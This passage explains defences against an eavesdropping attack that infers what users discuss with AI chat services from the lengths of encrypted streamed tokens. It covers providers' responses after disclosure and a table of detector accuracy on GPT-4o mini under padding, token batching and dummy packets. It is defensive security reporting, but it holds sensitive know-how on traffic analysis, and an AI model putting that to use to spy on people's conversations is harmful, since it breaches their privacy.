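Providers can hide a token's length by adding a random amount of meaningless text, called padding, to it before encryption. Cloudflare, a web services company, did this after Weiss and colleagues' study. McDonald and Bar Or began warning 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. Some others declined to act, and several never replied.

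McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Detector's score before | Detector's score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Padding leaves the timing visible, which may explain part of the remaining leak. The researchers judged that the attack was probably no longer a practical risk with padding, although better detectors could change that. Sending five tokens at a time worked much better for most of the other models they tried. Dummy packets keep the reply flowing smoothly but double or triple the traffic.

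Sending the whole reply at once would hide the length of each token but not the total length. Users would have to wait for the full reply before reading any of it, and providers stream replies to avoid that delay.
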